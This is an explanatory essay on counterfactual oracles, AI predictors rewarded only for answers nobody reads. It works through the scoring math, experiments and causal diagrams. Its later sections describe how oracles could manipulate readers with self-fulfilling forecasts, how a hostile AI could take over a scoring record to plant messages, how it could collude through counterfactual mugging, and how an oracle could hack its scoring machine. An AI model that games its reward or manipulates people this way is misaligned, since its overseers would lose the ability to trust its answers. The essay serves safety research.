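The experiment in which 201 people adapted to an AI's fixed predictions about which boxes they would take comes closer to a measurement, but it involved individual choices in an artificial game. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect the influence of predictions on outcomes. In principle, researchers could randomly assign different forecasts to similar groups and compare the outcomes. This is feasible for a school that makes thousands of predictions a year, but much harder for a bank run or a national election, where everyone hears the same forecast and the event happens once.

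## The counterfactual oracle and its reward for unread answers

A newspaper's AI that predicts bank runs can improve its expected score by announcing one, because depositors read the announcement and the score depends on what they do next. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can't gain this way. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it predicts what would happen if the answer went unread.

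The counterfactual oracle builds on a cruder safeguard, in which operators always shut the oracle down before anyone reads its answer and never reward it. This gives the oracle no reason to manipulate its readers, but also no reason to tell them anything useful. The counterfactual oracle keeps this arrangement for most episodes. In a few episodes, picked at random, a machine scores the answer and no person ever sees it.

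### One episode, step by step

Suppose an investor wants to know what a company's shares will cost in three months.

1. She defines the quantity F, here the closing price on a given day, and names the source where an automatic system will look it up.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Call the erasure E, and suppose it has a probability of 1 in 100.
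4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, which ends the episode. Only then does the investor read o.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. The automatic system stores it, waits three months, looks up the price f and gives the oracle the reward S(f, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

In step 4, the oracle receives its reward of zero before the investor opens the answer, so nothing she does in response can increase that reward. Even the output e, which gets the system released in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, earns nothing if she reads it and is merely a bad forecast if the device erases it.

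The device has to be random, like the assignment of patients in a medical trial, so that the erased episodes don't differ systematically from the read ones. If the operators erased answers only on quiet trading days, the oracle would do best by forecasting prices for quiet days. The oracle also mustn't know the result before it answers, because every answer in a read episode earns zero and it would have no reason to prefer the accurate one. It shouldn't be able to influence the device either. Under the quadratic rule every score is zero or below, so the oracle would gain by preventing its answer from being erased.

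With one question a week and an erasure rate of 1 in 100, the investor goes without an answer about once every two years, and she must not ask another oracle the same question instead. A commenter on *Contest* suggested that a company selling an oracle's answers could buy "erasure insurance" and compensate customers who got no answer.

### Why a forecast has one best value

Let I_E equal 1 in an erased episode and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is

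R = I_E · S(F, o)

Read episodes contribute nothing to the average, so the expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score in erased episodes. Write E(F | E) for the average value the oracle expects F to have if an erasure occurs, and V for the variance of F in that case. Under the quadratic rule,

expected reward = P(E) · [−V − (E(F | E) − o)²]

Apart from the factor P(E), this is the formula for a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome. The founder's oracle could affect it, but in an erased episode nobody has seen o, and F cannot respond to it:

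E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o

Both V and E(F | E) are therefore fixed numbers, and the expected reward is highest only when o = E(F | E).

Announcing that a bank run was certain helped the newspaper's AI only because depositors reacted. In an erased episode, depositors don't hear the forecast. If the chance of a run is then 10%, announcing a certain run has ten times the expected loss of an honest forecast of 10%. Erasing only 1 in 100 episodes divides both expected losses by 100, so the honest forecast still has a tenth of the other's loss.

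An oracle that maximises this reward therefore has no choice about which numerical forecast to give, even if the reaction function has three self-fulfilling predictions. It can also give a forecast where no announced prediction could be correct, as in the Covid example, because it predicts what would happen if officials heard nothing.

A counterfactual oracle's best answer need not come true when people read it. In a worked version of the founder's story, Heitzig assumes that the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. A counterfactual oracle would therefore tell the founder 40%, although only 10%, 80% and 90% are self-fulfilling.

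Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, this design places no limit on the length of an answer. The investor can ask for 500 share prices at once. If the device erases the whole list, the oracle's reward is the sum of the 500 scores. Each score depends on only one report, so the best reports are the same as if she had asked for each price separately.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system. That is easy to believe if the system receives a single number and subtracts it from another, but harder if it has to judge pages of text.

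### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. In an erased episode, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. When people can see the forecast, investors and customers react to it, and a company that would have made b makes

0.7b + 0.6 × forecast

If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

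The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company in question, and its output was a forecast of that company's profit. It learned only from erased episodes, because it received no feedback in the others. Its average squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but levelled off well above zero in read episodes.

The remaining error is 0.3b, because a network that has perfectly learned the erased profits forecasts b, and the company then makes 1.3b. For the most profitable company, the forecast is 25 and the actual profit is 32.5. The average squared error over all 26 companies is about 19.

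A forecast p that stayed correct after publication would have to satisfy p = 0.7b + 0.6p, which gives p = 1.75b, or 10.5 for the company that would have made 6. Repeated retraining on read episodes would move the forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9, and gradually toward 10.5, while the counterfactual oracle's forecast stays at 6.

These results agree with the derivation but provide little evidence about safety. The network only had to learn 26 numbers and could not search for answers that would change what investors do. Each company also had just one self-fulfilling forecast, so there was no choice among several for the reward to remove. The experiment is more useful for showing what the answers mean. Someone who reads "6" as the profit the company is about to make will be wrong by 1.8 every time.

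### Separating the incentive from the ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) explain the design graphically in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They draw an agent's situation as points joined by arrows. One point stands for the agent's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow from one point to another means that the first influences the second.

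They proved when an agent can gain from controlling a fact. The first step is to delete the arrows that bring the agent information it has no use for. If no chain of arrows then leads from the fact to the reward, the agent has nothing to gain from controlling it, whatever the probabilities are. If there is such a chain, the agent has something to gain for at least some probabilities.

In a causal diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer turned out to be correct. The first gives the system the ability to influence the world, and the second gives it an incentive to do so.

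Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle as a system that uses a biased coin flip to choose between two modes. In read mode, its answer can influence the world, but the reward is zero whatever happens, so no arrow in the diagram leads into the reward. In reward mode, the system receives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, but nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The system would therefore gain from influencing the world only in reward mode, when it has no way to do so.

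Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, show the same idea in a single diagram, a "twin network" containing two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual copy. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, so no chain of arrows runs from the actual world to the reward, and the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

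Such a proof holds only if the diagram is accurate. Each missing arrow is an assumption about people and machines that could be false. An operator who reads answers that were meant to be erased restores the arrow from the answer to the world. A system may also have more ways to affect its reward than its designers included. *Understanding Agent Incentives* mentions that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score.

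### When the oracle picks the event

So far the investor has decided which quantity the oracle forecasts. She might instead ask which of three firms is most likely to win a contract, and how likely that is. The oracle then names a firm and states a probability o. In an erased episode, the automatic system sets F to 1 if the named firm wins and to 0 if it loses, and gives the oracle the reward S(F, o).

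A proper scoring rule ensures that the oracle states the true probability for whichever firm it names. It doesn't ensure that the oracle names the likeliest. In the family of rules built from a convex function g, an honest report of probability p has an expected score of g(p), so the oracle names the firm for which g(p) is highest. Suppose the three firms have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if nobody reads the answer:

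| Firm | Probability of winning | Expected score with g(o) = o² | Expected score with g(o) = 2o² − 2o + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

With g(o) = o², the oracle names A and gives its probability as 60%. With g(o) = 2o² − 2o + 1, it names C and gives 10%. Both functions are strictly convex, so both give proper rules, and both answers state a true probability. But while o² increases from 0 to 1, the second function decreases until o reaches ½, which gives the oracle a reason to pick unlikely events. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require g to be increasing when the oracle picks the event.

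The rule that fails is the familiar squared error, rescaled, since g(o) = 2o² − 2o + 1 gives S(F, o) = 1 − 2(F − o)². Squared error rewards certainty, and it is easier to be nearly certain that an outsider will lose than that the favourite will win. For g(o) = o², the rule has an extra F², which is harmless while somebody else sets the question. Once the oracle picks the firm, it can raise F² by naming one that is more likely to win.

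With a thousand firms, squared error would lead the oracle to name one with almost no chance. With two firms, at 70% and 30%, both would score equally, so the oracle could name either. Erasing the answer prevents the effects of reading it, but the scoring rule still affects which subject the oracle chooses.

### Erasure inside the oracle's model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures from the real world into a model. Holtman's oracle learns a model of the world from its records, then makes an edited copy in which people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle displays. It finds the answer that best predicts events in the edited copy and displays that answer on the real screen.

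The investor now gets an answer every time, but the oracle has a harder learning problem. It must predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, and its records contain no blank screens. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a solution, since they are a kind of exploration that supplies the missing cases.

Holtman also suggests a substitute, which is for the oracle to learn from recorded occasions when people asked about something else. An answer about next month's rainfall tells them as little about a software company's share price as a blank screen would, so the oracle could learn from what the share price did afterward. This works only if the other answers really were uninformative, and a rainfall forecast might well move the shares of a company that insures crops. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, an oracle that is wrong about what happens when its answer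 goes unread gets low scores in erased episodes. If all the erasures are imaginary, no event ever directly tests the oracle's predictions about a blank screen.

A blank screen is also only one of several ways for an answer to have no effect. The oracle might never have existed, or people might have read its answer and ignored it, and these worlds can differ. For example, investors who expect a forecast every Monday may become nervous when none appears, and a forecast conditional on erasure accounts for that nervousness. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that this depends on the exact counterfactual and on how the system represents it internally. It adds that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that nobody knows how to implement.

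Another variant drops the reward function. Paul Christiano had asked whether the design needed one, or whether a program that predicts the next item in a sequence would be enough. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that a sequence predictor can preserve the counterfactual without a reward.

Wei Dai, who won the prize for counterfactual questions in Armstrong's contest, similarly wondered whether the design was a roundabout form of supervised learning, in which a system learns to match answers that someone else supplied. The twin-network paper partly supports the comparison. A system trained on answers that never depended on its own output keeps answering as though its output had no effect, even after people start to act on it. But when a system learns from share prices after traders have seen its forecasts, the forecasts have influenced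 those prices, and erasures provide prices that the forecasts did not affect.

### Questions that suit the design

A suitable question has an answer that a machine can score within a reasonable time when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and the automatic system receives the result, because the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the unread ones.

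Counterfactual oracles are poorly suited to questions about distant outcomes. The twin-network paper considers asking for the best way to keep the climate healthy a hundred years from now. The system would get its first reward only after a century, which is probably too slow to train it.

In his 2019 contest, Armstrong asked entrants to state how long an episode would last and how to compute the outcome, and suggested that they also describe what the oracle's users would do in the counterfactual case. In one entry, the oracle would receive all the questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were due to close before a certain date, and would return a forecast for each. After an erasure, its score would be the points those forecasts would have earned on the site. This entry fits the design very well because outsiders have already worded the questions and will settle them, and every answer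 is a number.

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won $350 for suggestions of this kind. In one of them, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, in some future period. After an erasure, the researchers write their posts as usual, and a program compares the predicted posts with the ones that readers ranked highest. Without an erasure, the researchers read the predicted posts immediately and can build on work that would otherwise have taken them months.

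Wei Dai argued that the oracle would be safe because it would only show people something similar to what they would have written themselves. This argument has weak points, some of which came up in the discussion. The program that measures similarity might be open to attack, and the oracle might then write text that exploits the program instead of resembling any post. Another AI might also have written some of the top posts to manipulate people, and an accurate prediction would then deliver that AI's message early. Wei Dai's remedy for this was to have the oracle predict posts on a private forum inside a research team. A post also gives the oracle far more freedom than a number does, since many different texts may be about equally similar to the real one.

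In a related entry, the user promises that, if the oracle stays silent, she will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message she can to her past self. The oracle predicts this message, which could contain scientific results, the locations of disasters or winning lottery numbers. The entrant warned against relaying such messages from further in the future, because a hostile AI that arose in the meantime could tamper with them.

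Wei Dai also proposed asking for future newspapers and journals, which could give advance notice of disasters, but pointed out a dangerous gap. The oracle can't warn of any disaster that disables the oracle or its scoring system. If the system gives no reward once a disaster has destroyed it, the expected reward depends only on episodes where there was an erasure and the system survived, so the best report is the average value of F in those episodes. If such an oracle is asked whether a disaster will destroy its scoring system this year, the best report is 0% even if the true chance is 20%, which would falsely reassure a reader who didn't know about the gap.

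Some questions require the users to do something unusual after an erasure. To choose among the million AI safety projects in *Contest*, the users commit to funding two at random if they don't see the oracle's answer, and to comparing them after a year. They then ask which project would most consistently beat a random rival. The commitment gives the question a definite meaning, but it provides little evidence for scoring answers. If the oracle can score only when the project it named is the first one drawn, then with an erasure rate of 1 in 100, that happens once in 100 million episodes. With a shortlist of ten projects, it would happen once in a thousand episodes.

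The most ambitious of Wei Dai's entries is a system that asks the oracle what action a committee of humans would recommend next, and then carries out that action automatically. The committee could recommend asking the oracle more questions, so the system would behave like a highly capable agent. The oracle would still be rewarded for unread answers, but the system's safety would depend on the committee's judgement and on the people who connected the answers to machinery.

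### An answer about a world the reader has left

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer often describes the wrong world. It rests on the assumption that nobody learns the answer, and anyone reading it knows this assumption is false. The founder knew this when she asked, since she meant to read the reply. *Contest* partly concedes this, saying the answer might not mean anything real to its readers because it concerns a world "that we don't inhabit".

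Heitzig's formulas for the founder's case show how large the gap can be. The counterfactual oracle tells her that her chance is 40%, which is correct if she and her investors hear nothing. Once they have read that answer, her chance falls to about 31%, so she still doesn't know her actual chance. The answer has influenced her prospects even though no one chose it to discourage them and the oracle could not have gained by doing so.

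The gap is the difference between what happens when people read the forecast and what happens when they don't. For an eclipse the gap is zero, so an ordinary proper scoring rule would work just as well. For the 26 companies it is 30% of the forecast. The objection is therefore strongest for the questions that gave people a reason to want a counterfactual oracle.

For some questions, though, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman observes that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to become "self-negating prophecies". Suppose a regulator reads that a bank has a 40% chance of a run if nobody hears the forecast, and lends the bank money in time. The forecast was useful even though no run happened. Similarly, a school deciding which students need extra help wants to know who would fail to graduate without it. If the oracle's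 predictions had to remain correct after publication, it could name only students who would fail to graduate even with help.

Warnings of this kind are easy to misread because they take into account what people would do without seeing the oracle's answer. Suppose the officials in the Covid example have data of their own and, without any forecast, would impose distancing in nine out of ten dangerous seasons. Distancing always works in that example, so the chance of high case numbers in a dangerous season is 10% if nobody reads the answer. An official who takes the 10% to mean that distancing is unnecessary, and cancels it, will cause the outbreak, even though the answer was accurate and the oracle's reward did not depend on the result.

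The officials could get a clearer warning by committing to do nothing after an erasure. The oracle would then forecast the season without distancing. But the forecast would describe a real possibility only if they kept the commitment and let an epidemic run its course whenever the device erased an answer. Similarly, the school would have to leave its weakest students without extra help. A low erasure rate makes this rare but gives the oracle fewer cases to learn from.

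The founder can't use that solution if she wants to know her chances after reading the answer. Heitzig calls questions like hers self-referential and says that a counterfactual design has to set them aside. She can sometimes ask instead about something her reading won't change much, such as how many people in a distant city would buy her product at a given price. Or she can ask how the startup would do if she hired five engineers, provided she will actually hire them in some of the erased episodes. With either question, she still won't learn what will happen once her investors have seen the number.

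The Scientist AI programme has changed its approach to this problem. Heitzig cites two papers connected with the programme, from 2024 and 2026, that suggest asking only counterfactual questions. The later design from Bengio and colleagues instead treats the system's own output as set from outside, so the system can predict what would follow from giving any particular answer, or giving no answer.

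That design still uses the unread world as a baseline for comparison. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail estimates the odds of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it abstains. If giving the answer raises the odds by more than a set threshold, the system abstains. In the Covid example with well-informed officials, this check could block the 10% forecast, because it would count the outbreak that follows when the officials read it. The check's reliability depends on how accurate the system's estimates are for both worlds, and people will only ever observe one of those worlds.

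## When an unread answer is not isolated from the world

The argument for the counterfactual oracle requires two conditions to hold in erased episodes. The outcome must be independent of the answer, so that E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o, and the automatic system must score the answer correctly. Hiding one answer guarantees neither condition, because people may get the same information from another answer, and someone hostile may control the record that the system uses for scoring. Each failure adds an arrow that should be absent from Everitt and colleagues' diagram, which has actual and counterfactual copies of the world.

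### Asking again

An investor whose answer is erased still wants to know the share price, and could ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. The investor wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value if neither answer has any influence. But the first oracle is rewarded whenever E₁ occurs, whether or not E₂ does, so its best report is E(F | E₁). If it can predict that she will ask again, that average mostly covers cases where she reads the second answer and acts on it.

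The fictional companies from their experiment illustrate the size of this effect. A company that would make b = 6 without a forecast makes 0.7b + 0.6 × forecast when people read one. Suppose the erasure rate is 1 in 100, and the investor will ask a second oracle after an erasure but never a third. The second oracle's best report is 6, because she reads no forecast if that answer is erased too. When the first answer is erased, she reads the second oracle's 6 in 99% of cases, which brings the profit to 7.8, so the first oracle's best report is about 7.8. If she would also ask a third oracle, the first oracle's best report would be 8.8. If she kept asking until she got an answer, the only consistent report would be 10.5, the value that stays correct after publication.

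The first oracle still can't gain by exaggerating, because the second never sees its hidden answer. The harm is that the first oracle's forecast no longer describes a world without forecasts.

In a comment on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, a reader asked why the oracle shouldn't assume that all its later answers will also go unread, which would let the investor ask as often as she liked. Armstrong replied that if ε is the erasure rate, the probability of n erased answers in a row is εⁿ. With a rate of 1 in 100, that is one in a million for three answers. The oracle would base all its answers on that strange world, where its user would probably be very frustrated. He preferred to lower ε and keep the ban on asking again.

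In Holtman's variant, answers are erased only in the oracle's planning model, so any number of them could be erased without making a real person wait. But the oracle would then have to predict how people treat an oracle that never answers, and it has no records of people in that situation.

Lowering ε also slows the oracle's learning, because it learns only from erased answers. If ε is 1 in 1,000, someone who asks one question a week would supply an erased answer about once every 19 years.

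### Rephrased and related questions

The ban works only if people can tell which questions are the same. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to everything, and so to reword the question or break it into parts. The oracle would then learn from a world that its predictions on the topic had influenced. More generally, they point out that an oracle's answers to different questions are logically connected, so the answers people can read may reveal the one they can't.

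Suppose the investor asks for the profits of all 26 companies in separate episodes, and the device erases only the forecast of 6. She then asks a new question, the companies' total profit, and reads 325. The 25 forecasts she already has add up to 319, so she can recover the erased one by subtraction.

She could have avoided this by putting all 27 questions into one episode, since the design lets a single erasure hide the answers to many questions. But that doesn't help with a question she thinks of a month later.

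A stricter rule would bar the investor from consulting any oracle about anything between an erasure and the outcome. Nobody would then have to judge which questions are related. With an erasure rate of 1 in 100, an investor who asks weekly about prices three months ahead would spend about 12% of her time waiting. At 1 in 1,000, she would spend about 1%. But the forecasts would describe a world in which she has no oracle's advice for three months, and she might trade quite differently in that world.

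Neither rule removes the influence of answers that people read before the erasure. In Wei Dai's proposal for predicting forum posts, researchers who read January's predictions will build on them in February, even if the device erases February's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an extreme case, where a model treats the text it is predicting as its own output. Almost anything is then a valid prediction, because whatever the model writes is the text it was predicting. The reaction function is f(p) = p for every p. According to the paper, developers will probably fix this for commercial reasons, since a model in that state is useless.

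### Two oracles with different owners

An investor can't make a competitor follow the rules she sets for herself. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where nobody reads its answer but people read the other oracle's.

The profit formula shows what follows. Suppose a bank and a hedge fund each publish forecasts from a counterfactual oracle, and each has its own random device. Investors react to the average of the two forecasts when they can read both, and to the remaining one when a device hides the other. For the company with b = 6, and ignoring the rare episodes in which both devices hide their answers, the best reports are

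bank's forecast = 4.2 + 0.6 × fund's forecast

fund's forecast = 4.2 + 0.6 × bank's forecast

Either oracle alone would forecast 6. If both start at 6 and learn from the profits they observe in their own erased episodes, their forecasts climb as they would under repeated retraining on read episodes and approach 10.5, the only value that satisfies both equations. Allowing for double erasures at a rate of 1 in 100 lowers this limit only to 10.4.

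Both oracles follow the design exactly and forecast their erased episodes correctly. But hiding one forecast changes almost nothing, because investors can read the same number elsewhere. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle in such a group is indistinguishable from an ordinary one.

Investors in this company may even be better off, since 10.5 is still correct after they read it and 6 is not. The founder of the startup has more to lose. In Heitzig's worked version of her story, her chance is 40% if she gets no answer. Two counterfactual oracles that start from that figure and learn from each other's effects would predict 31%, then 23%, 17% and 14%, and end at 10%. If both started above 80%, they would end at 90%. This brings back the choice among self-fulfilling predictions that erasure was supposed to eliminate. Neither oracle chooses a prediction for its effects, but whoever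 sets the starting figures may decide the startup's fate. Oracles that reason alike might also coordinate without communicating, as Christiano's genies might.

### When the loop settles down

In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) worked out when several predictors that keep retraining in a shared world will converge. They use a matrix whose entry in row i and column j measures how strongly predictor j's output can move predictor i's best response. The matrix's spectral radius is the long-run factor by which influence grows or shrinks with each round of retraining. If it is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining reaches it from any starting point.

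For the bank and the fund, the matrix is

| | Bank's forecast | Fund's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the bank's best report** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Effect on the fund's best report** | 0.6 | 0 |

The matrix has a spectral radius of 0.6, so the forecasts converge on 10.5 from any starting point. The zeros are there because each oracle learns only from episodes in which its own answer is hidden, but erasure does not change the two entries of 0.6.

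The direction of influence matters as well as its strength. If investors ignored the fund's forecasts, the bank's oracle would forecast 6 and the fund's would forecast 7.8, the company's actual profit. The spectral radius would then be zero, because no forecast's influence would return to the oracle that made it. If there were three oracles and each readable forecast added 60% of its own value to the profit, the spectral radius would be 1.2 and the forecasts would rise without limit.

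Above 1, there is no general guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed examples in which the losses of every learner that relies on local information grow in proportion to time, at least over a limited period. The guarantee also doesn't cover the startup, because when the forecast is near 80%, changing it by one point moves the true chance by about 1.2 points. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) studied a related model where each predictor's influence is a fixed weight, like the capital that lets a hedge fund move prices. Such systems can go from stable to chaotic if the learners update too aggressively.

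These theorems are about systems that retrain on observed outcomes. They don't settle what two very capable oracles would do if each could predict the other's answer.

One remedy is for all the owners to use the same random device. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) observed that otherwise the oracles learn from one another, because an erasure hides only one of their outputs. Both oracles would output 6 if the device always hid the bank's and the fund's answers together, but about 7.3 if each answer stayed readable in half of the other's erased episodes. Partial cooperation therefore helps less than full cooperation, which would require rivals to go without their forecasts at the same time and would have to include everyone whose forecasts move the market.

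The problem extends beyond counterfactual oracles. Bengio and colleagues state the safety guarantee in their 2026 design for a disinterested predictor only for a single predictor, and leave interactions among several predictors to future work.

### A world without any oracle

An owner might try to escape the loop by asking what would happen if her oracle did not exist. Rubi and Johannes argue that this can also lead to a self-fulfilling forecast. People in that imagined world would still want a forecast, so they would build another oracle and ask it. That oracle would in turn predict a world without itself, in which people build a replacement, and so on. The answers would pass back along this chain until they settled on such a forecast, even though only one oracle really exists.

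The owner could instead ask about a world in which nobody can build an oracle. This breaks the loop, but the answer describes a world very different from ours. Rubi and Johannes think that a world without AI might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It is also unclear what the imagined world would have to exclude, since trading programs already make predictions that move prices, and people can inflate an asset bubble without machines.

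Training is a further obstacle. The original design works because people can hide an answer and record what happens next, but they can't have one question in a hundred resolved in a world where oracles are impossible. Since nobody could check the oracle's picture of that world, training might favour a picture that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

Simply telling the system to assume such a world could make the question inconsistent with what the system has learned. Bengio and colleagues warn that any answer to an inconsistent question may count as valid, so a premise meant to leave the oracle no choice could let it choose any answer.

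Rubi and Johannes also consider replacing the oracle, in the imagined world, with a much simpler forecaster that gives fixed forecasts. Suppose it always repeats last year's profit, which was 6. In the imagined world, investors react to the 6 and the profit becomes 7.8, so the real oracle reports 7.8. Once the simple forecaster is fixed, only one answer is correct, and it describes a world fairly close to ours. But the answer depends on which forecaster people specify. If the simple one always forecast 20, the real oracle would report 16.2, so the real oracle must not influence the choice of forecaster.

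### Who controls the record

In the cases so far, the automatic system has scored every answer correctly. Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run this year, and the system looks up the result in a public register. Before the year ends, an attacker takes over the register and enters a run that never happened. The oracle is rewarded for matching the register, so if it foresees the takeover, it will forecast a run. It must answer before the device determines whether to erase the answer, so it gives the same false forecast when people will read it.

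Wei Dai calls this "reward takeover". The hostile party could be an unfriendly government or a misaligned AI, and it might not exist yet when the oracle answers. The party only has to be predictable, and doesn't need to contact the oracle or break into its box.

The damage depends on the kind of answer. If the true chance of a run is 10%, and there is a 5% chance that a hostile party will control the register and enter a run, the best report is 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. A takeover with probability q can move a forecast of a probability by at most q. A forecast of a share price can move much further, because the price has no fixed upper limit. With the same 5% chance that someone will record a price of 1,000 instead of 20, the best report is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69. The investor could reduce this risk by fixing a range of allowed values in advance.

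Text is much more exposed. Suppose an oracle must predict next year's most popular forum post, and scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The best guess at a human-written post might have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. But a hostile AI trying to make the oracle reproduce its message can choose a text that is easy to predict. If there is a 1% chance that it will control the forum by then, its message is ten million times more likely to match than the best guess at a human post. Scoring partial similarity would narrow the gap, because an imperfect guess would also get some credit.

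An oracle could also draw its answer at random from the texts it considers possible, in proportion to their probability. It would then produce the hostile message 1% of the time, and over 100 answers the chance of getting the message at least once would be 63%.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats predicting other AI systems as a major challenge. In a single, harmless sample it presents, GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it, which suggests that the model already treated an AI as a likely author. The paper also warns against asking for text that is very unlikely to exist. A complete solution to the alignment problem dated today would be so surprising that a predictor might infer that a malign superintelligence had deceived everyone, and then write what that superintelligence would have written.

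Training on a fixed set of records removes part of the problem. In the 2026 design from Bengio and colleagues, a later takeover of a register can't change the scores in the current training run, so an attacker would have to corrupt the records before training begins. The design assumes that nobody has selected the data with hostile intent. Released answers may still affect the records used in a later run.

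### The price a future AI would pay

A counterfactual oracle is harder for a hostile AI to exploit than an ordinary one. The oracle earns its reward only after an erasure, so the AI must falsify the record in a world where nobody has read the oracle's answer. The people who would read its message and act on it are in the world without an erasure, which from the AI's point of view never happened. As Wei Dai pointed out, the AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain something in another.

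Decision theorists call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks you for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay after tails. You gain nothing by paying now, but before the toss it is better to be the kind of person who would pay.

An AI that considers only its present situation would refuse, and the oracle would have no reason to reproduce its message. An AI that judges its policies as if from before the erasure might well accept. At an erasure rate of 1 in 100, it would give something up in one case and could gain in the other 99. Lowering the rate to 1 in 1,000, as Armstrong suggested to discourage repeated questions, would make the deal even more attractive. An AI that already controls the register may also have to give up very little. The oracle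 needs no unusual decision theory, because it only has to predict what the record will show.

Oracles with overlapping forecasts could carry such a message further back in time. Suppose a hostile AI would arise in 2040 regardless of the oracles' answers. In 2038, an oracle that forecasts three years ahead could reproduce the AI's message, and people who read it might build the AI that year. A similar oracle in 2036 would then have a hostile AI within its range and could pass the message back again. Each step requires an erasure in only one oracle's episode, while people go on reading the other oracles' answers.

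The pause that prevents related questions would also break this chain if everyone observed it. After an erasure, nobody would consult any oracle until the forecast period ended, so no later oracle could help the hostile AI appear before then. A shorter forecast period would also help by leaving an AI less time to arise and take control of the record. Neither precaution works if a hostile AI appears within the forecast period without an oracle's help.

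### If the oracle suspects a simulation

Wei Dai's list of unsolved problems includes a stranger version of captured scoring, in which the hostile party isn't on Earth. The oracle might conclude that it is probably running in a simulation whose operators will eventually change its training signal. It would then give whatever answer it expected them to reward. An oracle on the real Earth with the same evidence would reason the same way and give the same answer, which might help the operators take over the real world.

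In the founding paper of the Scientist AI programme, Bengio and colleagues address a closely related worry, that some theories which explain the data well might also contain hidden goals. Their system halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a hidden agenda that takes ten bits to describe would make that probability 1,024 times lower. They add that planning on behalf of such an agenda would use up computing power and make the theory's predictions worse. They say the threat needs more research.

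The second part of this reply is weaker against the theory of a simulation that matches the real world exactly until its operators intervene, since that theory predicts all the past data equally well. Only the penalty for length still counts against it. A theory with a weight of 1 in 1,024 can move a probability forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But it could dominate the prediction of an exact text if the best ordinary guess had a one in a billion chance of being right.

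### The scoring machine is part of the world

In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner questioned whether anyone could isolate the scoring from the oracle. A physical machine has to compute the score from the answer, so even an answer that no person reads has some effect on the world. Turner argued that if the owner responds by making the machine very hard to hack, she again faces the problems of keeping an AI in a box, with a system that is still looking for ways to hurt her.

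Wei Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller with the right precautions. The answer would sit in a memory buffer, with as little processing as possible, while other people or systems established the result without seeing it. A program would then measure the distance between the answer and the result. People could safely read the question throughout, since only the answer needs to be isolated.

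This reply is fairly convincing for a single number of fixed length, but much less so for pages of text, where an attacker has far more material to exploit.

Wei Dai later conceded more of Turner's point. Suppose one system tries to minimise the error that the machine computes, while another tries to minimise the true distance between its answer and the recorded result. They behave identically as long as neither can tamper with anything. Given the chance, the first would hack the machine, and the second might alter the recorded result to match its answer. The owner needs a system that gives its best forecast as though it had no influence on the result, even when it does. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether training could produce one.

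## Whether training would produce a system that follows this reward

The argument for the counterfactual oracle applies to a system that already maximises its reward. Developers can't program this goal into a neural network directly. They adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers score well on examples. The resulting network may or may not be the reward-maximising oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe.

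### Erased episodes as training examples

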